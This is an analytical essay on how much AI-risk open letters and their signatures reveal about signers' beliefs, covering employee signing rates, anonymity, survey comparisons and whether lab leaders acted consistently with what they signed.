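The sunk cost of signing is usually a minute's work and perhaps some mockery online. A signature ties the signer's hands only through reputation, because critics can accuse signers of hypocrisy if they later act against the statement. How much this matters depends on what the statement commits the signer to. An executive can sign the extinction statement and go on training larger models without contradicting it. Someone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would have to do something like lobby against the pacing tools to break a commitment.

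An ordinary employee's largest costs are probably installment costs. The employee's name stays online for years, where future managers and employers can find it, and the employee can't know how they will react. Quek expects audiences to give less credit for these costs because they lie in the future and may never occur.

Signing involves almost no reducible cost, meaning an upfront cost that the signer's later actions can offset. A signer whom people ridicule today may get credit later if the danger proves real, but that doesn't depend on anything the signer does. A lab that starts building the equipment to verify a slowdown has already done some of the work a slowdown would require, while its chief executive's signature doesn't reduce that work.

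### Do employees pay for signing?

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier labs to sign the superintelligence statement, but none accepted. An employee of one of the top companies told Tegmark he would have signed if he hadn't feared the professional consequences, according to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Tegmark then invited other nervous employees to tell him how many colleagues would have to sign before they would.

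Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He disagreed with the statement and wouldn't sign it, but he encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign and didn't believe they would suffer for it. He suggested they ask the colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety rules for the largest AI models. As far as he knew, none of the petition's signers had met pushback. They had publicly contradicted their employer, since OpenAI opposed the bill, so their experience is a reasonable test of whether employees suffer for signing.

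Barak's account is still one person's impression of one company. An employee who misses a promotion may never learn why, and Barak would be even less likely to find out. A former OpenAI employee replied that Barak couldn't protect anyone from retaliation by other people, and another commenter added that nobody could offer real protection in the future. Barak agreed that there were no absolute guarantees and that some people might worry about what a later employer would think.

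The record at Google is less reassuring, although most of it concerns subjects other than AI risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cites the firing of Timnit Gebru, a Google AI ethics researcher who had clashed with managers over a critical paper, though Google maintained that she had resigned. Platformer also describes a quieter response at technology companies, which is to break up the team of employees who speak out and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. About 1,200 people signed a petition against Google's work for US immigration enforcement, but one of its organisers says in *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace* that many colleagues hesitate to sign and that "the expectation of retaliation is very widespread".

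Google has also made organising harder. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Fortune (2026). Circulating a petition now takes more effort, even if no one is harmed for signing it.

Neither Tegmark nor Barak names anyone whom a lab has punished for signing a statement about AI risk. But employees decide whether to sign based on the consequences they expect, so a mistaken fear of punishment discourages them as much as a justified one. That fear can deter even people who are convinced of the risk. A co-founder with a fortune in shares can sign safely, while a new engineer whose visa depends on the job may not dare to, however worried they are about AI. The list of signatories will then overrepresent people who are secure as well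 as people who are convinced.

### What do the withheld names tell the audience?

"Pacing the Frontier" addressed this fear by letting people withhold their names. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267 of the 1,134 launch signatories (24%) did so.

That share is a poor measure of how many signers feared their employers. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists or abuse from strangers. Other people may have been too afraid to give their names even to the organisers, so they don't appear at all. It also isn't always clear who counts as anonymous. A well-known OpenAI employee appears as "Roon", an online pseudonym, but says in a post that Zvi quotes that the signature was under a real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

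A smaller letter had a higher share of anonymous signers than "Pacing the Frontier". The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and six of the 13 withheld their names. They were criticising their own employers, whereas the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were asking a government for help. Thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison, but the higher share is what one would expect if people hide their names when signing is risky.

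Signing anonymously carries almost no risk, but it also brings no publicity, so an anonymous signer is unlikely to be trying to look responsible in front of colleagues. A named signature carries more risk but can also bring more credit, so it isn't necessarily more sincere. Public comments expose signers further because they link their names to particular opinions in their own words. Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a comment by launch day.

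### How many employees signed at each company?

On the evening of the launch, the researcher Andrew Trask estimated signing rates for three companies. He searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Zvi reproduces Trask's figures.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
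| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

The signature counts are fairly reliable. A text search could count some people twice if their comments were displayed, but the slightly earlier totals from akrolsmir give 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

The employee numbers from LinkedIn are much less reliable because they depend on what people write on their own profiles. They can include people who have left and miss people who have no profile. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) provides a rough check for OpenAI, putting its workforce at fewer than 10,000 in February. With 10,000 employees the rate would be 3.5%, so the error looks small unless the company was changing size quickly.

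Google's rate has a worse problem, because the signatures and the employees are counted from different groups. The 199 signatures come from anyone who gave Google as an employer, including a security chief for media customers at Google Cloud, while the 10,219 employees seem to be roughly the staff of DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, which would make the rate 0.1%. If the LinkedIn figure for DeepMind is about right, DeepMind's true rate is below 1.9%.

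Errors of this size would not eliminate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. One of the employee numbers would have to be wrong by a factor of three for the two companies to have had equal rates.

Even accurate signing rates wouldn't show how many employees agreed with the statement. Nobody has published how many of them knew about it before launch, and the totals include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers who train models. Zvi infers that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The rate among senior researchers could therefore be several times the company average.

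### What does an employer's endorsement change?

The companies rank in the same order by signing rate as by support from their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed, and the company had helped with the wording. At Google, senior figures such as DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed, but Google didn't endorse the text as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The rates are consistent with at least two explanations. Employees may feel freer to sign when their managers approve, or Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over how to develop AI responsibly, may have hired more people who worry about AI.

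Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the two companies announced their support only after the statement went live, which limits how much of the launch-day totals the formal endorsements can explain. But an employee who saw the chief scientist's name on the list could already infer that signing was safe.

A signature is less informative when the signer's employer is friendly to the statement. The figures below are invented and assume that worried employees care more about the cause and so accept more risk to sign.

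| Employer's attitude | Worried staff who sign | Unworried staff who sign | Likelihood ratio of signing | Likelihood ratio of not signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Neutral | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| Approves | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Expects everyone to sign | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 0.33 |

When an employer is hostile to signing, a signature is strong evidence that an employee is worried, but a missing name is almost no evidence either way because nearly everyone stays off the list. When the employer expects everyone to sign, refusing takes courage, so the audience learns little from a signature but a good deal from a refusal. In that case, if half the employees are worried, one who doesn't sign has only a 25% chance of being worried.

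Anthropic was far from the situation in that last row in July 2026. About 90% of its employees had not signed by the end of launch day, so an employee who stayed off the list was one of many. Senior staff may have felt more pressure to sign, because outsiders would notice their absence.

Employees can also gather many signatures without management's help. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter asking their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI. It began with more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, and its organisers also verified signers and let them remain anonymous. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. "Pacing the Frontier" had 521 signatures from the same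 two companies at launch, so the letter that put pressure on management was at least as popular as the statement that OpenAI had helped to word. The number of people who sign evidently depends on the urgency of the issue and the reach of the organisers as well as the cost of signing.

### What have people given up outright?

Some people in AI have risked much more than a signer does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. Under its terms, he expected to lose his vested equity by refusing. He put this equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, at about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

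Kokotajlo's refusal is still informative because he expected to lose the money when he refused. Refusing also separates committed critics from other employees, as Spence's theory requires. Anyone leaving stood to lose their equity by refusing, but only someone with criticism they cared about voicing got anything in return, so a contented employee would have signed and kept the shares. The refusal is very good evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecasts any more accurate.

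A resignation is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another researcher who resigned, have said they lost trust in OpenAI to develop AI safely and honestly. Leaving a well-paid job is a sacrifice if the next one pays less. But other people have left OpenAI and done very well. Amodei left over differences in "vision and approach" and co-founded Anthropic, as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* recounts. Ilya Sutskever, another signer of "Pacing the Frontier", left in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. How much a researcher gives up by resigning depends on their other options, which are excellent for the most sought-after researchers.

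The researcher Helen Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* and sat on OpenAI's board. The report criticised the launch of ChatGPT for the race it may have set off and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, Claude, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes. Sam Altman reprimanded Toner in an email, writing that the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times account that Futurism summarised.

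What followed is partly in dispute. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's claim that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and she lost her seat. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported her claim that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic to pressure her during the crisis.

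Toner lost her seat after a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, which she says had been years in the making, so it would be wrong to attribute that loss to the report. The reprimand and the alleged campaign against her are more closely tied to it. She kept her position at CSET, and ChinaTalk later interviewed her as CSET's new head in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. Her case shows that a critic can suffer badly with one audience and still do well with another. Outsiders may also know little about these consequences at the time, since the email became public only because the board crisis did.

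Companies can incur costs too. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to NDTV, Amodei said the company held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He says the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. *Decoding Intentions* treats that lost ground as an installment cost. Amodei's explanation flatters him, and a small company might have had other reasons to wait, but the delay is documented.

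In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". A company that only wanted to appear principled could have signed a statement, which would have done it far less harm.

### What do signers gain?

Critics of the labs argue that lab leaders profit from sounding alarmed. A warning that AI could escape human control also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract customers and investors. A company that calls for regulation may also hope for rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, which economists call regulatory capture. A licence or safety test that costs $10 million would be a minor expense for a frontier lab but could bankrupt a start-up. An industry-wide slowdown might also help the leading company keep its lead.

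In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, answers both charges by saying that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and that every signer he knows is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because taking the warning at face value would be disturbing.

His testimony is some evidence, since he knows some of the signers and most critics don't. But his assurance that his colleagues are sincere is itself cheap talk, and explaining why critics are suspicious doesn't show that they are wrong. Notebookcheck answers people who think the warnings are marketing by pointing out that these signers build the systems for a living. That shows the signers are well informed, but not that they are disinterested, since employees with shares in an AI company would gain from publicity.

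The commercial risks of asking for regulation are a better answer. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. As a result, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan reported. By the time "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, everybody at these companies had seen that convincing Washington of a model's dangers could take the model off the market, which makes such warnings a very risky form of advertising.

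This answer is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture than against the charge of marketing. The government had already begun to intervene, and a lab that expects rules anyway has good commercial reasons to help write them. OpenAI's part in wording the statement fits that motive, but it fits a sincere one equally well, because a lab that wanted to slow down safely would also need rules that bound its rivals. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which may be both true and convenient. Either motive would lead a lab's chief executive to support the same text, so that support can't show which motive the executive has. It would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if the executive backed a rule that hurt their own lab more than its competitors.

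Both charges are weaker against ordinary employees. One more name on a list of 1,134 has no noticeable effect on the company's sales or its influence over regulators, so an employee who hoped to profit in these ways would have little reason to sign. For the same reason, employees' expected loss on their shares from signing is close to zero, which weakens the common defence that signers risked their own wealth by asking the industry to slow down. A slowdown might well reduce the value of those shares, but a single signature barely changes the chance of one.

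## What do signers mean by their signatures?

Even if nearly all signers are sincere, the audience still has to work out what they are sincere about. The pause letter is a good case to check because it asked for a more specific action than the other three statements, and because two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned some of its signers within weeks.

### Did the pause letter's signers want a pause?

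For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%), including interviews with 21 signatories. The participants included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of these signers had much hope that labs would pause training their most powerful models for six months, as the letter asked. Some liked the idea, including Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, who thought it would "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". But several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request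 and the reasons for it were wrong. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to "stop doing what it's doing". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole text.

Most of them didn't share the letter's more apocalyptic fears either. They worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

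Many had signed to get attention, and Perilli thought nothing else would have drawn as much from the press and regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, expected regulators, not the signatures, to make the difference. Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. All the participants agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and none thought the free market could be fully trusted with it. A signature on the pause letter was therefore good evidence that the signer held those two beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the signer wanted a pause.

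The study has serious limits. It was written for a university course, was not peer reviewed, and describes most of its findings with phrases such as "almost none" instead of counts. Three-quarters of the people the students emailed contributed nothing. Signers with reservations had more to explain than those who simply agreed and may have been more likely to take part, so the study may exaggerate how common reservations were. Most interviews took place a month or more after the letter came out. By then, critics had attacked the pause and no lab had adopted it, so some signers may have played down their earlier hopes. The participants were all early signatories, and their views may not resemble those of the tens of thousands who signed later.

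However, the interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them. Vardi and Perilli are enough to show that some people sign specific demands they don't support, though the study can't establish how many.

Their behaviour makes sense if they compared the letter with silence instead of with the letter they would have written. On a scale of policies from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (the full pause), anyone whose ideal is above 5 is closer to the pause than to no restraint, and so has reason to sign. If signers expect the letter to move policy only from 0 to 2, anyone whose ideal is above 1 has reason to sign. An ambitious demand that nobody expects to be met can therefore attract people who want very little restraint.

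### What did commenters on "Pacing the Frontier" endorse?

The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the ability to slow AI development, without saying whether anyone should use it. Some of them gave their own views in the 70 public comments that akrolsmir copied on launch day. The table sorts these comments by what the signer endorses.

| What the comment endorses | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
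| Keeping a slowdown available as an option | 18 | Dawn Song, Meta: "we may never need it" |
| A slowdown at some later point | 1 | Ethan Perez, Anthropic: "problems we need more time to solve" |
| A slowdown now or soon | 6 | David Clyde, OpenAI: "a near-future negotiated slowdown" |
| Less haste, without a clear call for a slowdown | 6 | Max Kaufmann, Anthropic: "Things are going too fast" |
| No position on slowing down | 39 | Ali Egal, Anthropic: "Think of all we love" |

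Some of these placements are debatable. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon "urgently want" an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, but he asked only for the option, so he counts in the first row. Moving a few comments between rows would not change the main result, which is that at most about a dozen of the 70 commenters wanted a slowdown immediately, and more wanted only the option.

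Even the 18 who wanted the option disagreed about how desirable using it would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI opposed slowing down while competitors kept advancing.

Other commenters were unsure what "pace" meant or gave it their own meaning. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted "much more clarity" about it. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down means deliberately moving more of the industry's effort into safety research, not reducing the pace of research and development.

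Two commenters hoped the list would create common knowledge, but of different things. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted people to know that mechanisms for coordination might be needed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wanted people in every lab, and in China and the US, to see that the others also "think we need to slow this down". The signatures support Schulman's version fairly well, but they can't establish Klingner's because Sawyer and Moore also signed.

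Press coverage could easily give readers the stronger impression. Axios quoted the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race. The headline of Nolan's article mentioned an "AI slowdown plan", although Nolan explained in the first sentence that the tools were for use only if a slowdown became necessary. This conditional plan better describes what most commenters who took a position wanted.

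The commenters are only 6% of the launch signatories, and they aren't representative. Meta employees were 5% of the signatories but wrote 20% of the comments, while Anthropic employees were 47% of the signatories and wrote 31%. Only five of the 267 anonymous signatories commented. People also had more reason to comment if they wanted to qualify the text or go beyond it, so those who didn't comment may have been more content with the wording.

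### Can signers agree with the words and want something else?

Signers of the October 2025 superintelligence statement could add an explanation of up to 600 characters. Nate Soares, who later criticised "Pacing the Frontier" as vague, used his to call the race to superintelligence "suicidal". But he had doubts about both of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. He thought scientific consensus would not be enough to make superintelligence safe, and he didn't want to give the public a veto over progress.

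Another signer, Tsvi, hesitated because the statement seemed to imply that building superintelligence would be fine once the two conditions were met. Tsvi thought it would often be too dangerous even then, but signed anyway, explaining, "I technically agree with the statement as worded".

A supporter who privately circulated the statement before its release wanted people with very different views to sign it. The supporter told researchers that they could sign and keep trying to build superintelligence safely, and drafted sample comments for them. One was for a person who thought that never building superintelligence would be "an immense tragedy" and wanted to wait only until it was safe. The supporter also told lab employees who agreed with the statement that signing would make things easier for colleagues who had signed.

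Tsvi and Vardi used different standards when deciding whether to sign. Tsvi checked that the sentence was true as written, so Tsvi believes at least what it says. Vardi mostly rejected the contents of his letter but signed after weighing its likely effect, so the text is a poor guide to his views, which could be stronger or weaker than it suggests. Benjamin Rosman, another participant in the MIT study, described the looser standard when he said that signers weigh a document up and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Unless signers explain themselves, the audience can't tell which standard they used.

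### What does a missing signature mean?

People may not sign a statement because they reject its demand or fear their employer, but some people who agree with it and feel free to say so don't sign either. A researcher explains in *We Should Slow Down* that he was "categorically in favor" of "Pacing the Frontier" but didn't sign because he was on holiday while it circulated.

Cases like his weaken the evidence from missing names but not from signatures. Take the earlier example in which 60% of worried executives and 20% of the others sign a statement. If all of them see it in time, a missing signature halves the odds that an executive is worried. If only half of each group sees it, 30% of the worried and 10% of the others sign. A signature still triples the odds, but a missing one now multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If only a tenth of each group sees it, a missing signature multiplies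 the odds by about 0.96, so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

Other people agree with a statement but decline to sign it. Before the superintelligence statement came out, another group of organisers privately sent a sentence supporting a ban on superintelligence to people who had researched AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Most of these researchers worked outside frontier labs, so fear of a lab's management probably doesn't explain many of the refusals.

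The organisers published the reasons they heard from people who shared the view but wouldn't sign. Some had already taken a public position and saw no need to endorse a one-sentence summary. Others wanted more accurate wording or a mention of the issue that mattered most to them. Some were happy to give opinions about facts but thought that backing a policy required more deliberation. Others doubted that they counted as experts or didn't want to put themselves forward. A few objections were to the ban itself, for example that there was no mechanism for lifting it.

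Some researchers had a tactical reason not to sign. They thought the AI safety community had limited political capital and should save it until a catastrophe made politicians willing to act. The organisers replied that a good response to a crisis depends on people knowing beforehand what experts think, and that the public takes experts' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. But they accepted that it was reasonable for people to refuse if the sentence didn't accurately express their views.

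The organisers gave no numbers, so it isn't clear which reasons were common. But several of them apply most strongly to people who have thought hard about the danger. A researcher who has warned the public for ten years adds less by signing, and someone with a detailed position will find more to object to in a single sentence. A list of signatories may therefore leave out some of the most worried experts, while including people like Vardi who don't mind signing a text they mostly disagree with.

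### What do anonymous surveys add?

Unlike signers, survey respondents don't have to endorse someone else's wording in public. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. These answers are three years old but remain a standard benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared them with the answers of 241 language models.

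A respondent who gave the median answer, a 5% chance of extinction, could reasonably sign the extinction statement, since a risk that large would justify a good deal of effort to reduce it. Someone who put the chance at 50% could reasonably sign it too. A reader could tell these two people apart by their survey answers but not by their signatures.

The survey also had a known sample. AI Impacts, the group that ran it, says in its *FAQ* that the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues. Of these roughly 20,000 people, 15% took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents to encourage people with no strong opinions to reply.

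The organisers know how many people they asked, so they can calculate how much refusals could distort the result. About half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. The true share among all 20,000 could be anywhere from about 7%, if every researcher who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 93%, if they would all have given at least 5%. That range is very wide, but nobody can calculate one for the pause letter, because nobody knows how many people could have signed it.

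AI Impacts could also test whether worried researchers had been more likely to reply. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. Some groups were less likely to take part, including women and people who had been undergraduates in Asia. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower participation probably reduced the overall figure slightly.

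The results can be very different when people join a group because they care about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. The mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience's question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. But people who sign open letters also choose to take part, and readers who treat their views as typical of the field could be just as far off.

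People also decline surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people invited to take one in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. The survey counts him as a nonrespondent, whereas a petition would have no record of him.

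Surveys also record disagreement. Tech Brew (2025) described a survey in which about 40% of AI researchers disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. A petition against rapid development could have collected thousands of researchers' names without showing that others were in favour.

Support for slowing down now appears to be widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These researchers and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" are different groups, but the result suggests that the comments on that statement may understate support for a slowdown. Nobody asked the 39 commenters who took no position whether they wanted one, and many of them might have said yes.

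Questions can also show what a belief depends on. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An expert who thinks this way could support preparing for a slowdown without wanting one yet, as many of the commenters did.

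Survey answers can be careless, though, because respondents don't have to defend them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. People who sign a public statement may have thought about it more carefully, since others can ask them to explain it. Anonymous surveys also hide the individual views of the people with the most power over AI. Because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", outsiders know something about his views and can compare his signature with what he does next.

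## Do signers act on what they signed?

In early September 2026, weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier", Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before he wrote this, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The release contradicts his signature only if the text he signed ruled it out, and it counts against him personally only if he had a say in it.

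### What does each text require?

A signer can break only a commitment that the text contains. The table gives a literal reading of each statement.

| Statement | Conduct that would contradict it | Conduct it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training a model above GPT-4's level during the six months; lobbying against a pause | Founding a lab; training weaker models |
| Extinction statement | Dismissing the risk; resisting every serious measure against it | Building and selling larger models |
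| Superintelligence statement | Lobbying against a prohibition | Any work on AI short of superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Lobbying against pacing tools or an international effort to develop them | Training at full speed; never using the tools |

Only the pause letter's signers asked labs to stop training anything immediately, so most charges of hypocrisy against lab leaders fail if the statements are read literally. No head of a US frontier lab signed the superintelligence statement, so it offers little to test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers of "Pacing the Frontier", told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

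The literal test is lenient, though. "Pacing the Frontier" also warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Someone who believes this should act differently from someone who doesn't, even where the text demands nothing. A signer can therefore comply with a statement and still give the audience reason to doubt that they believe it.

It also matters how much control a signer has over the company's decisions. Amodei runs Anthropic, so it is fair to compare his signature with what Anthropic does. Pachocki leads OpenAI's research but presumably has less influence over its lobbying, and most of the engineers on the list control neither research nor lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies, so it is fair to judge their endorsements by their lobbying. Google didn't endorse it, and its lobbying is a poor guide to what its employees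 meant when they signed.

An ordinary employee who is worried can argue internally, move to safety work or leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Staying in the job is therefore weak evidence that a signer isn't worried.

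### Is it consistent to warn of the danger and keep building?

Many outsiders are baffled that people who fear AI keep building it. In autumn 2026, the view that they should stop became known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". On this view, anyone who thinks their lab is recklessly building a world-ending technology should leave at once and warn the press and governments.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against SURA. He wanted to keep open a fallback in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that people who simply want to win would in practice follow the same plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagreed with Alexander, but pointed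 out that he still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

A lab head can consistently believe that everyone would be much safer if all labs slowed down, and that slowing down alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. Such a person is like the hunter in a stag hunt who will hunt stag if the other hunter does. But a lab head who never wants to slow down would say the same thing, and would act the same way while rivals keep racing. Continuing to train models is therefore almost no evidence of whether a lab head would slow down if the others did.

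Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a lab has options between stopping for good and carrying on. It could pause on its own terms, move its researchers to alignment and product work in the meantime, and resume if nobody followed. If Irving is right, the belief that only collective restraint is worthwhile justifies refusing to stop permanently but doesn't obviously justify refusing to try a short pause.

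Lobbying and inspection are better tests. Someone who sincerely wants collective restraint gains from a law that binds every lab, including their own, and from inspectors who can confirm that rivals comply. Someone who uses the collective argument as an excuse would lose that excuse under such a law.

### What did Musk and OpenAI do in 2023?

Elon Musk is the best-known signer who seemed to do the opposite of what he signed. He incorporated a company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date of the pause letter. He announced xAI in July, and the company released its first model, Grok, in November.

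None of this clearly broke the letter's terms. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the first Grok scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Around the launch, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. This is a version of the view that restraint is worthwhile only if it is collective.

The timing still weakens what an audience can infer from Musk's signature. The letter criticized an out-of-control race between labs that he was preparing to enter. A six-month pause in training the most advanced models would have helped a newcomer catch up, so even a founder with no interest in safety had a reason to sign. If founders who worry about safety and founders who only want to compete are about equally likely to sign, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a signature is weak evidence of concern.

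Signing the pause letter also did little to constrain Musk. When he backed a call to slow down in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk "had pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, overlooking the letter he had signed. Breaking a commitment can damage a signer's reputation only if people remember the commitment.

OpenAI's record around the extinction statement is harder to interpret. In June 2023, three weeks after Altman's signature appeared, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, six days before the statement came out, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the law, but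 he took this back within days.

Neither action contradicts the signature. Both came before it, and the Act's "high-risk" category mainly covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which have little to do with extinction. Altman had also asked the US Senate that month to license the most capable models. Someone who feared future systems but wanted to sell current ones might do all of this, but so might someone who supported future rules to avoid immediate ones.

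The computing power OpenAI gave to safety research is a more direct test of whether it treated extinction as a priority. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Sutskever, who had also signed the extinction statement, co-led the team. Fortune later reported that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and the company dissolved the team in May 2024. If the report is accurate, OpenAI withheld resources from work its leaders had called a priority. That is evidence against the company and against Altman as its chief executive, but much weaker evidence against Sutskever, whose team was refused the computing power.

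### Why did the labs pause in 2026?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of "Pacing the Frontier" were consistent with their leaders' earlier statements but added little to them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Altman and Pachocki had already proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement. Altman also said that OpenAI helped shape the wording, which is a further reason to give its endorsement little weight, since a company is unlikely to help write a commitment it expects to find hard to keep.

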